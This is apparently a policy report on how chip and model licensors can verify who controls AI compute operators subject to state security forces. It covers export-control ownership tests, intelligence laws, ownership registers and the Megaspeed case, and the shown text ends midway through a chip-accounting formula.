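# Verifying who controls AI compute and model access when the operator answers to a state's security forces

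## What has to be verified, and what security forces can compel

Suppliers of advanced AI models and the specialised chips that run them often attach conditions to their use. The US government requires export licences for high-end AI chips bound for many countries, and companies that own AI models may forbid particular uses in their contracts with customers. In both cases the machines may be in someone else's building, and the supplier has to find out whether the customer keeps to the conditions.

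The *licensor* is the party whose permission the customer needs: a government that licenses chips, or a company that licenses a model or a cloud service. The *operator* is the organisation that runs a data centre, rents out its computing power ("compute") or hosts a model. Checking on an operator is much harder when it takes orders from a state's *security forces*, meaning its military, intelligence services and police. The *host state* is the state whose law and security forces reach the operator's staff and buildings. It may be the licensor's rival, its partner or its own government, as when a US company supplies a model to a US military network.

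More than one state can claim jurisdiction over an operator. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that international law allows a state to claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. Kenya can therefore claim jurisdiction over a US-operated data centre on its territory, and the United States can claim jurisdiction over the operator. In the paper's sample of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Whether a government with a legal claim can compel the operator depends, the researchers note, on its enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

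### From the chip maker to the user

*Provenance* is the documented record of where chips, computing power or model access came from and which parties they passed through. When several thousand AI chips go from a US chip maker to a data centre in a partner country, the chip maker knows its direct buyer, usually a manufacturer that builds the chips into servers, and can record serial numbers. The server seller then ships the servers to a distributor or directly to the data centre. Export papers name a recipient, an address and an end user. Up to this point the licensor has documents to check, but the seller and the buyer wrote them.

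Those papers cover only the period before the machines were installed. After that, one firm may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may run them. Researchers who work from public sources often cannot identify the operator. Richardson and colleagues could identify none for 53% of their projects, which accounted for 36% of the investment value. That figure probably overstates how often a licensing government would not know the operator, because some of the projects were only plans and had no operator yet, and the government has application files that the public cannot read. It is a fair measure of how often an outsider relying on press reports and announcements would not know.

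Renting makes it even harder for the licensor to trace who is using the chips. The data centre sells computing time to a cloud tenant, which may be in a third country and may resell it to tenants of its own. No goods cross a border, so there is no customs entry. The operator has an account name, a payment record, some network addresses and a count of the chips in use, but the licensor sees none of this unless the operator hands it over.

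The tenant may in turn host a model, loading the *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and answering requests from users. A company that serves its own model from its own machines can see those requests, but it can't see requests to a copy of the weights running on a network with no outside connection. Security forces are natural customers for such networks. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, public affairs director of Google Cloud, told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company's fully disconnected systems, including AI, were doing very well in defence and financial services, according to the official record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026).

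The user comes last and is usually the party the licensor knows least about. A whole office can share one account, and a contractor with valid credentials can pass the system's answers to an intelligence service. Those answers are ordinary text, code or lists of names, which anyone can copy without keeping a record of the machines that produced them.

### Three separate questions

A licensor who asks whether an operator is "safe" is asking who controls the operator, what runs on which machines, and who uses the result. Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others. A privately owned operator with no suspect shareholders can rent half its chips to an army, while a company owned by a defence ministry may mostly run weather forecasts. Even a licensor who knows for certain that a given rack serves a given chat model does not know from this who is using the model.

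The technical literature has mostly studied what runs where. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a verifier must check that *declared* uses of compute, the ones the operator reports, took place as claimed. The verifier must also establish that there are no *undeclared* uses, either in spare capacity at known data centres or in hidden ones. An accurate log of declared work is of little use if it omits a tenth of the chips. They want methods that hold up even against states determined to conceal a violation, but they consider only very large uses, involving thousands of chips over several months. An intelligence service can query a finished model with far fewer chips, so much of what a licensor worries about would fall below that threshold.

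### Ownership and appointments

Security forces can direct an operator through four channels: ownership and appointments, legal compulsion, people inside the firm, and physical access to the machines.

Ownership is the most familiar of these. Whoever holds a majority of the shares normally decides who sits on the board. *De facto control* is the power to direct an operator without a majority, through appointments, law, finance or coercion. It leaves fewer records, and US officials have had to ask who controlled Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and G42, an Emirati AI group.

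An ownership arrangement that shuts out one state's influence can let in another's, and can reduce what the technology's licensor sees. S3NS, a French cloud company controlled by the defence group Thales, runs on Google technology and is meant to keep sensitive French data beyond the reach of foreign law. Geraud de Lescazes told the Assemblée nationale that Thales alone was in command of S3NS, that Google had an observer's seat with no vote or veto, and that the French state is Thales's largest shareholder. This will reassure a French ministry that fears US influence. But if Google wanted to know whether French security forces were using its technology against its terms, it would face an operator tied to the French state through Thales, and it would have no vote there. Nothing suggests any misuse at S3NS.

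### Legal compulsion in China

China's National Intelligence Law, adopted on 27 June 2017 and amended in 2018, is the usual example of a general duty to help. Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translation used in Tanner, 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*) and to keep secret whatever they know of that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies "demand that concerned organs, organizations, or citizens provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation".

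Translators differ over the verb in Article 14, *yaoqiu*, which can mean either "request" or "demand". The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a publication of its intelligence service, uses "request", while Tanner uses "demand". The penalties are a better guide to how much choice a company has. Under the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces dismissal on the agencies' recommendation, a warning, detention of up to fifteen days, or prosecution (Article 28). Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking secrets of intelligence work, which an engineer would risk by telling a foreign licensor about a secret demand.

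The text gives some support to a narrower reading of the law. Article 7 has no penalty of its own, Article 28 punishes obstruction but does not mention a mere failure to help, Article 8 requires respect for human rights, and Article 27 gives everyone a right to report abuses of power. Tanner replies that the drafters never defined "obstruction" or distinguished it from a failure to cooperate, and never gave anyone an explicit right to refuse. He also found no procedure for suspending an improper demand, and companies may be able to complain only to the agencies themselves. A manager who risks fifteen days in detention is unlikely to rely on the narrower reading when officers demand help.

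The law's reach abroad is less certain. Huawei submitted a legal opinion in 2018 that its foreign subsidiaries and their employees fall outside the law's territorial jurisdiction, but a Swedish law firm concluded in 2019 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could fall within it. A licensor whose operator is, say, a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company cannot treat the question as settled. More than one statute is also relevant, because Article 8 of the Counter-Espionage Law, in Lexis China's translation (2023), contains a separate duty to assist the authorities and keep state secrets.

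### Legal compulsion in the United States, seen from Europe

European customers of US cloud companies have a similar worry about Washington, and three US powers lie behind it.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges US providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when served with a valid US warrant or order, wherever the data are stored. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly authorise surveillance of non-Americans whom they reasonably believe to be abroad, for up to a year at a time and without a warrant for each target. A special court reviews the procedures, not the individual targets. Providers who receive a directive must give the government the information, facilities or assistance it needs and must keep the operation secret. The 2024 renewal of section 702 ran to April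 2026, so whether it is still in force depends on what Congress has done since. A judge can also issue a gag order forbidding a provider to tell a customer about a warrant, and the FBI can attach a secrecy requirement to a national security letter, a demand for customer records that it issues without a judge's approval.

The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists two witnesses from Microsoft France for a 10 June 2025 hearing of a French Senate inquiry into public procurement, including Anton Carniaux, its director of public and legal affairs. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that Carniaux could not guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass customers' information to the US government without the express consent of the French authorities, though he added that this had never happened. He said Microsoft had to comply with US requests unless they were formally unfounded. The company wanted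 to tell the customers concerned, but first had to ask the US authorities for permission.

According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, Carniaux also cited company transparency reports in which no European company had been the subject of such requests in recent years. But US law lets companies publish their counts of national security demands only in broad bands, and the lowest band starts at zero, so a reader cannot tell whether a company in that band received no demands or several hundred.

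Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, testified under oath before the Assemblée nationale in May 2026 that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority. She added that under the CLOUD Act a judge must first find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a specific, serious crime. Section 702, the power that serves the intelligence agencies, requires no such finding. Her statement about past disclosures may well be true. But a US order would normally go to the parent company, and a gag order could keep its recipients from telling colleagues in Paris, so an honest witness in France could give the same testimony even if Microsoft had disclosed data.

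The two legal systems differ in the recourse they offer. Tanner points out that corporations and foundations have repeatedly challenged national security letters and their secrecy clauses in US federal courts, and he found nothing comparable in the Chinese law. Independent courts make abuse less likely, but they are less help to an outsider who wants to know whether an order exists, because much of this litigation happens under seal.

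### People inside the firm, and physical access

Security forces can also approach a company's staff directly. In June 2023 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) warned in a *Safeguarding Our Future* bulletin that Chinese law may force locally employed Chinese nationals at US firms to assist intelligence work. Article 12 of the National Intelligence Law lets the intelligence agencies set up cooperative relationships with individuals and entrust tasks to them, and Articles 23 to 25 provide for protection, resettlement and compensation for those who help. A single administrator can create an account, alter a log or copy a file without the directors knowing, so the directors may sign a false assurance to the licensor in good faith.

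Security officers who can enter a server room may not need the staff's help for long. Under Article 16 of the same law, officers with the proper papers may enter restricted premises and examine or take files and articles. Article 17 allows them to requisition communications equipment, sites and buildings, and to set up their own workplaces and equipment there. They must return what they took and pay compensation, but the law doesn't require them to tell a foreign licensor. Most states have some power of search and seizure, and a state that wants to use a data centre on its own soil can post guards there whether or not its laws allow it.

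### Why this differs from ordinary fraud

Due diligence developed as a way to deal with dishonest companies. A buyer who fears fraud looks into the seller's past, compares its statements with public records, and goes to the police or a court if something is false. These steps assume that the lie starts with the company and that the institutions around it are neutral.

Suppose instead that the operator is honest. Each year the licensor sends a questionnaire asking whether any military body uses the machines, and in the first year the manager truthfully answers no. In the second year an intelligence service orders the company to set aside some of its servers and keep the order secret. When the questionnaire arrives again, answering yes would be a crime at home and refusing to answer would reveal the secret, so the manager answers no. A gag order may formally require only silence, but obeying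 it means lying when asked directly. The manager's record of honesty did not predict the false answer, and the threat of losing the licence did not prevent it, because the manager had no choice.

The state that gave the order may also keep the company register, run the police and appoint the judges. Article 18 of China's intelligence law lets the agencies ask customs to exempt them from inspection, so even border records can be incomplete. The host state can also punish candour. NCSC notes that China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law allows countermeasures against anyone who helps to carry out foreign sanctions, with no stated threshold for what counts as help, and that the Data Security Law enables Beijing to refuse foreign governments' requests for data. In an ordinary fraud case, three records that agree are much stronger evidence than one, but here all three may come from offices that take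 orders from the same ministry.

Still, a state that conceals something risks exposure, because every engineer, clerk and customs officer who takes part might talk. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their methods for this reason, but they note that the value of these programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A small diversion inside one security agency may need only a handful of people, while a false history for an entire data centre needs many more.

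### The test of reliability

A verification method is reliable only to the extent that its result depends on something that neither the operator nor the host state can forge, withhold or compel. The same test applies to every kind of evidence, whether the host state is a rival, a partner or the licensor's own government.

Forging means making false evidence, such as a register extract that names the wrong owner. Withholding means keeping back true evidence, such as an access log or the key to a server room. Compelled evidence is harder to spot. If security forces make a director sign a false certificate, the signature is genuine, so an expert who examines it will find nothing wrong.

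A licensor can make withholding evidence count against the operator. Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can raise a presumption of a violation, and that an agreement on AI could make the refusal itself a breach. An export licence or a model contract could include the same rule. The rule works only for evidence that the licensor knows to ask for, so it would not cover a server room that inspectors do not know exists.

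The result of the test also depends on the host state and the question. Suppose a US chip maker keeps its sales ledger on its own computers in California. If the host state is China, neither the operator nor Beijing can easily alter the ledger, so it is good evidence of who first bought the chips, though not of who rents them today. If the operator is a contractor to a US intelligence agency and the licensor is a company that supplied the model, the ledger is inside the host state, whose authorities may be able to order the chip maker to keep quiet about it.

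## Ownership records and legal tests of control

Licensors usually check ownership first, because companies already have to file records of it. A government or model company writes a test into a rule or contract, such as a ban on buyers with a Chinese parent company, and someone then checks the buyer's records. An operator directed by a security service may still pass, either because the test is badly written and the operator truthfully meets it, or because the test is well written but the records are false.

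### The ultimate-parent test for advanced chips

The broadest US ownership test for AI chips is based on where the buyer and its *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of its ownership chain, have their headquarters. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company if either headquarters is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. The rule applies wherever the buyer is located, so exporters need a licence to send these chips to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia, just as they would to send them to the parent.

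For a year, many exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another part of the regulations as part of a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the new system. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the older requirement remained in force. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added in June that the requirement also covers products containing the chips.

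Some Chinese firms may have bought a lot of hardware in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relays a South China Morning Post report that Chinese AI firms had used subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia to buy chips legally. The newspaper cites one unnamed source's guess that the number of servers was in the hundreds of thousands. It is doubtful that the purchases were legal, since BIS maintains that the requirement never lapsed. Either way, the guidance did little about machines already in place, because it lets "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice.

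The same test now applies to users who rent computing power. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

The May guidance sets no ownership percentage and defines neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent company". These gaps hardly matter for a wholly owned subsidiary, but they matter a lot for a firm with an office in Singapore, founders in Shenzhen and a Chinese fund holding 45% of its shares, because such a firm may have no parent company. The founders of a Chinese company can also set up a holding company in Singapore and move the senior managers there, and every document they file about it could be true. US officials' questions about who owned Megaspeed mattered partly because the answer would determine whether the guidance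 covered the company.

### The Affiliates Rule

The United States also restricts foreign organisations by name through its Entity List, which covers those that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them. Traditionally, the restrictions did not extend to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. A listed company could therefore set up a firm under a new name, and an exporter who checked that name against the list would find no match.

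BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register on 30 September 2025. If listed parties together own 50% or more of a foreign company, the rule subjects it to the same restrictions as those owners. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of Company D, the rule covers D as well.

Control without ownership doesn't trigger the rule. If a listed party holds a large minority stake in the buyer, or its directors sit on the buyer's board, that is only a *red flag*, a warning sign that requires the exporter to look further. BIS says extra care is needed because ownership structures in some jurisdictions are opaque, and accurate data on them are hard to get.

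The rule makes the exporter responsible for establishing who owns the buyer, and the exporter is liable for an unlicensed shipment even after an honest mistake. If an exporter can't work out how much of a buyer a listed party owns, it must settle the question, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. This applies the principle that withheld evidence should count against the operator. But National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that an unknown percentage is a red flag only when the exporter knows that a listed party holds some stake. An operator will have trouble buying if it admits to a listed shareholder but is vague about the percentage, and it may avoid that trouble by hiding the shareholder completely.

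The rule is not in force. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025, and the Federal Register notice said it would return automatically a year later. On 9 November 2026, according to National Law Review, BIS published a final rule at 91 FR 70789 that extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the new date to the US-China trade truce, under which Washington agreed to suspend the rule and Beijing agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. China was therefore able to negotiate the suspension of a rule that it could not have evaded by forging or withholding records.

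The law firm Crowell & Moring also tells exporters that the duty created by the new red flag continues during the suspension. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's November 2025 notice, which suspended every change the rule had made to the regulations. Older duties to follow up on warning signs still apply.

### A worked example

Suppose the Affiliates Rule is in force and a fund on the Entity List owns 40% of operator A. The fund also owns 60% of company B, which owns another 30% of A. Because the fund owns more than half of B, the rule covers B, and B's entire 30% counts towards the total. The fund and B together hold 70% of A, so an exporter needs a licence to supply it.

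Now suppose the fund sells 11% of B and keeps 49%. The rule no longer covers B, so none of B's stake in A counts. Under the rule, the fund owns only 40% of A, so A is not covered either. But the fund's economic share of A, found by multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding the results, falls only slightly, from 40% + (60% × 30%) = 58% to 40% + (49% × 30%) = 54.7%.

In a third version, the fund owns no shares in A or B, but A's articles of association give the fund the right to appoint A's chairman.

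| The fund's position | Share of A that counts under the rule | Economic share of A | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of A and 60% of B | 70% | 58% | Yes |
| 40% of A and 49% of B | 40% | 54.7% | No |
| No shares, appoints A's chairman | 0% | 0% | No |

The threshold can also be too broad. BIS copied its method from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces financial sanctions. In one of OFAC's examples, a sanctioned person owns 50% of one company, which owns 50% of a second. The second company is covered although the person's economic share of it is only 25%. A rule of this kind can therefore cover a company at 25% while missing another at 54.7%. Still, exporters can apply it without judging anyone's intentions, and companies that already screen for sanctions know how to do it. BIS asked for comments on a lower threshold, but that would only change how much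 the fund had to sell.

In the second version, an exporter who knew about the 49% stake would still face a red flag. In the third, a search of shareholders would find nothing about the fund.

### Tests that ask about control

Other US tests would take into account the right to appoint a chairman. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in US businesses, defines control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to decide important matters affecting a company. Its regulations list many sources of that power, including a dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share, a contract and an informal arrangement to act together. Important matters include selling the main assets, closing a facility and dismissing senior managers.

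Whether the fund controls A under this definition depends on what the chairman can do. A chairman who can dismiss the chief executive very likely has enough power, but one who only has one vote among nine may not. To establish the chairman's powers, a reviewer needs A's articles, its shareholder agreements and any side letters, and has to trust that the set is complete. CFIUS can demand documents from parties that want to invest in the United States, and it can recommend that the president block the deal. A chip exporter asking the same questions of a data centre in Malaysia has much less leverage.

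The US defence department reviews companies that need access to classified information for *foreign ownership, control or influence*. This test is broader still. A company meets it if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work, again whether or not anyone has used that power. Companies fill in a form on which they report foreign shareholdings of 5% or more, foreign directors, debts to foreigners, foreign income, and nominees' holdings of 10% or more of any class of voting shares. A fund that had lent A its start-up capital would have to appear on such a form even if it held no shares.

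These broader definitions depend more on what the company chooses to disclose. A company that signs a false answer in the United States risks prosecution and the loss of its contracts. If the operator is abroad and its country's security forces have ordered the false answer, it has more to fear from them than from the US government.

AI companies have begun to write ownership tests into their terms. In September 2025 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, barred companies controlled by owners in places where it does not offer its products, such as China, regardless of where those companies operate. The ban includes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. A joint venture with exactly 50% such ownership would not meet that threshold, though the general wording about control could still cover it. Anthropic cannot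 legally compel another company to hand over its shareholder agreements, so it has to rely on customers' declarations, public and commercial records, and signs such as payment details. Its practical sanction is to close the account.

### Nominees, state funds and golden shares

A *nominee* is a person or company that holds shares in its own name on someone else's behalf. Many nominees are ordinary banks and brokers, but others exist to hide the *beneficial owner*, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Torres Trade Law gives the example of a sanctioned person who owns 60% of a company and "sells" a 20% stake to a relative or a shell company. The person now owns 40% on paper but may run the company as before. In the worked example, the fund could do the same with its 11% of B.

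Recent OFAC cases show that ownership papers can appear to be in order even when an investment firm is handling a sanctioned person's money. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes penalties against two US firms that had handled money for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch under US sanctions since 2018. GVA Capital, of San Francisco, had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not blocked because no blocked person owned half of it. IPI Partners, of Chicago, had similar legal advice and written assurances that the investor was neither sanctioned nor acting for anyone who was. OFAC fined GVA about $216 million in June 2025 and settled with IPI for about $11.5 million that December.

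In both cases OFAC relied on what the firms' senior staff knew from dealing with Kerimov and his representatives. That evidence was in the United States, in the files and memories of people US investigators could question. If a Chinese or Emirati intelligence service placed shares in a data-centre company with a trusted businessman, the people who knew would mostly live under that service's jurisdiction. OFAC also uncovered both schemes, so they provide little evidence of how often nominees succeed.

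In March 2026 OFAC published guidance on sham transactions. The warning signs a licensor could look for in an operator's history include a sale to a family member or close associate, a sale on terms no independent buyer would accept, a transfer shortly before or after sanctions, and evasive answers about a former owner's role. In the worked example, a sensible licensor would want to know who bought the 11% of B, when, and with whose money.

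A government can spread its holdings in an operator across a sovereign wealth fund, a pension fund, a development bank and several state companies. The Affiliates Rule counts only the stakes of listed parties and companies they own at least half of, so unlisted state funds could own all of an operator without triggering it. The ultimate-parent test would catch a subsidiary of a Chinese state company, but not one owned by a partner government. A state fund's shareholding also doesn't show that security forces direct a company. Norway's oil fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies worldwide, which is not evidence that Norwegian intelligence runs them.

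A *golden share* gives its holder special rights out of proportion to its size, such as a veto or a seat on the board. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The US government also obtained a golden share in US Steel in 2025, when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel. France holds both a golden share and ordinary shares in Thales, the defence group that controls S3NS. Under a 50% rule, a 1% stake counts only as 1%, whatever rights come with it. The CFIUS definition mentions special shares, so a reviewer who applied it would at least ask what the share allowed its holder to do.

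### How accurate ownership registers are

A company register mostly contains information that companies have submitted. A clerk or a computer checks that the form is complete, but few registrars have had the staff or the powers to check whether the information is true.

Some of the best evidence comes from Britain, which opened a public register of "people with significant control" in 2016. The campaign group Global Witness analysed the register in *The Companies We Keep* (2018) and found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, and five people who between them supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies. The registrar has since gained the power to reject suspicious filings, and Britain began to phase in compulsory identity checks for directors and owners in November 2025. These changes should stop companies from listing toddlers as owners, but they won't expose an adult nominee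 who has a valid passport and has agreed to be listed.

A second British register covers foreign companies that own property in the country. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and Summers, 2023) found that essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public for 71% of about 152,000 properties. The law itself allowed many of these gaps, for example by keeping details about trusts from the public, so the figure does not measure how many owners lied.

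False ownership information often enters through the firms that set up companies, before anyone files a form. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers, some of them obviously risky, and sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Many places have tightened their rules since the experiment.

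None of these studies measures the share of plausible entries that are false, which is the figure a licensor would most want. To measure it, researchers would need to know the true owners of a large sample of companies from another source. They can count entries that name infants as owners or leave fields blank, but a competent nominee looks like any other shareholder. The published figures therefore probably understate the problem for an operator that a state has worked to disguise.

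Access to ownership records has also become worse in some places. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down, on privacy grounds, the rule that gave the general public access to member states' registers of beneficial owners. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted US-formed companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government. China began collecting beneficial-ownership information in November 2024 for its authorities and for institutions that must check their customers, such as banks, but a foreign chip exporter cannot simply look it up. A European ministry that wanted to know who owned or controlled a small US operator might find less in official records than it would about a British one.

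### Laws that obstruct inquiry

A licensor who doubts the register can hire investigators to interview former employees, visit addresses and collect old filings. This work has become risky for investigators in China. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, a US due-diligence firm, and detained five Chinese employees. In April they questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain & Company, and in May state television showed raids on Capvision, which puts clients in touch with industry experts. The authorities later fined Mintz about $1.5 million for carrying out statistical surveys without approval.

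China's revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. The law had long covered state secrets, and it now also covers other documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. A contract between a data centre and the army would plausibly be covered, and so might the data centre's customer list if it included a police bureau. Investigators can't tell beforehand which questions are illegal, so they will probably avoid asking about the security services.

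Article 36 of the Data Security Law adds another obstacle. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. Serious violations carry company fines of up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). On its face, the article doesn't stop a company from answering a private supplier's questionnaire. But the supplier may have to pass the answers to BIS, which enforces export law, so a cautious Chinese lawyer would advise a client to say little.

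These laws make it hard to interpret an operator's refusal to disclose records. An operator with nothing to hide may withhold its shareholder agreements because it fears a fine, and one that works for military intelligence can give the same reason. A licensor can still refuse the licence, and often should, but it can't treat the operator's refusal as proof of a hidden owner. A favourable report from local investigators deserves less weight for a similar reason, since they may have avoided looking where they were likely to find problems.

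Secrecy rules protect other security forces too. They may forbid a US contractor from telling a model company which intelligence agency it serves, and an investigator who obtained the classified contract could face prosecution in the United States.

### What ownership records can prove

Ownership records are much better at establishing a link than at ruling one out. If a 2019 filing names a defence ministry's holding company as a shareholder, a licensor can usually believe it, because the operator has no obvious reason to invent a connection that will make it lose a licence. Copies outside the host state, such as a stock-exchange prospectus in London or a register extract archived in a commercial database, are especially useful because they will survive even if the host state rewrites its own register. The link may be out of date or an innocent investment, but it gives the licensor something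 definite to ask about.

No collection of records can establish independence in the same way. The licensor would have to rule out any nominee, side letter, loan or informal understanding, and only the people who would have made such an arrangement could confirm that none existed.

Even a complete and accurate ownership record would not show whether a state can legally compel a company to cooperate. Chinese law requires a private company with one honestly registered owner to assist the intelligence services, just as it requires a state-owned company to.

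## Two investigated operators: Megaspeed and G42

US officials have looked into two large buyers of AI chips over suspected links to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has a Singaporean director and parent company on paper, but who really directs it is disputed. G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, openly has a security official as its chairman. A licensor therefore still has to find out different things about each company.

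### Who ran Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Shilov describes 7Road as a gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion*, while US Senator Tom Cotton called it government-owned in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (Cotton, 2025).

Company-register records in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* show that Megaspeed has existed since 2015, although press reports often date it to 2023, when it changed its name and owner. It was called 7Road International until March 2023, when its shares also passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who became managing director that month. In November 2023 Swiftdata, a Singapore company only weeks old, became the sole shareholder, and Huang's listed post ended. Tan Yong Pong,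 a Singaporean, had joined Swiftdata's board on 31 October and joined Megaspeed's less than two weeks later, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

An exporter who bought a register extract in 2024 would therefore have seen no link to China except in the older entries. But the US Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, called Huang Megaspeed's chief executive as of June 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), called her the "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers". Singapore's police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. A chief executive doesn't have to sit on the board, so the list of directors may have been accurate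 and still have misled anyone who relied on it.

Megaspeed's assets grew from $32.9 million to $2.98 billion during 2024, while its liabilities grew from $22.9 million to nearly $3 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*. Khaleej Times adds that the company spent only $844,555 of cash on investments that year. Lenders, leasing companies, suppliers or customers who paid in advance must therefore have financed almost all of the growth. A creditor who is owed most of a company's assets may have more say over it than the sole shareholder does, and the share register wouldn't identify that creditor.

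One possible source of Megaspeed's finance is Apex, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The Straits Times reports that Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to press reports relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The arrangement could have been an ordinary lease or a payment for computing time, and we can't tell whether it gave Alibaba any control without knowing its terms.

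C4ADS, a US non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, examined Swiftdata's ownership. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) describes a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. That wording does not identify a controlling Chinese owner.

Cotton's letter summarises a New York Times investigation that found near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia, where the few employees said they rarely saw the executives. In November 2026 The Straits Times could not get into Megaspeed's registered address and found an interior-design firm at Swiftdata's. None of this is strong evidence, because many honest companies register at an agent's address and a cloud company needs few office staff.

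More importantly, Cotton's letter says that most of the executives were based in China and that Tan lived in Shanghai. Megaspeed therefore answers to several host states. Malaysian police can enter the data centres, Singapore keeps the company register, and Chinese security officers can visit the managers at home. If those officers gave an order, the evidence of it would be in China.

### What Megaspeed imported and what visitors saw

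Bloomberg estimated from trade data that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's relaunch in 2023 and November 2025. C4ADS repeats the figure but takes it from press reports, so it is not a second estimate. The estimate is stronger because the trade records come from outside China. They are good evidence that the hardware reached Southeast Asia, but they don't show where it went next.

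Several visitors have since gone to look, including US officials who, according to Cotton's letter, found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The chips may have been boxed because someone planned to ship them to China, or because the site still lacked electricity or cooling, which often arrive later than the servers. The officials would have learned much more from a second visit to the same boxes some months later than they did from the first.

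On 24 June 2025, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Huang. The US statement describes the check as an enforcement action, while Singapore's ministry calls it voluntary. The ministry says the servers under investigation had only passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia. The agents could question managers and read documents in Singapore, but they could not have counted those servers there.

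Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed sites, and the company says it found no evidence of diversion. Nvidia knows its products better than any inspector, and can recognise a genuine chip and look up its serial number. But it earned a lot of money from Megaspeed and, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*, approved it as a customer within four days. Nvidia's general assurance also can't replace a published count comparing the chips seen at each site with the chips sold.

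These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because the parties are answering different questions. Nvidia was asking whether the chips had left the permitted countries. According to Shilov's summary of the New York Times report, Megaspeed allegedly made chips available to Chinese companies *or* re-exported them. If Chinese customers rented the machines over the internet, an inspector could find every chip in its rack even though Chinese companies had used them. For most of this period, US chip rules left considerable room for such renting.

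### Comparing import records with installed chips

To find out whether chips are missing, an investigator has to account for every route by which they could properly have left the racks:

missing = imported − (installed + in storage + sold on locally + lawfully re-exported + returned or scrapped)

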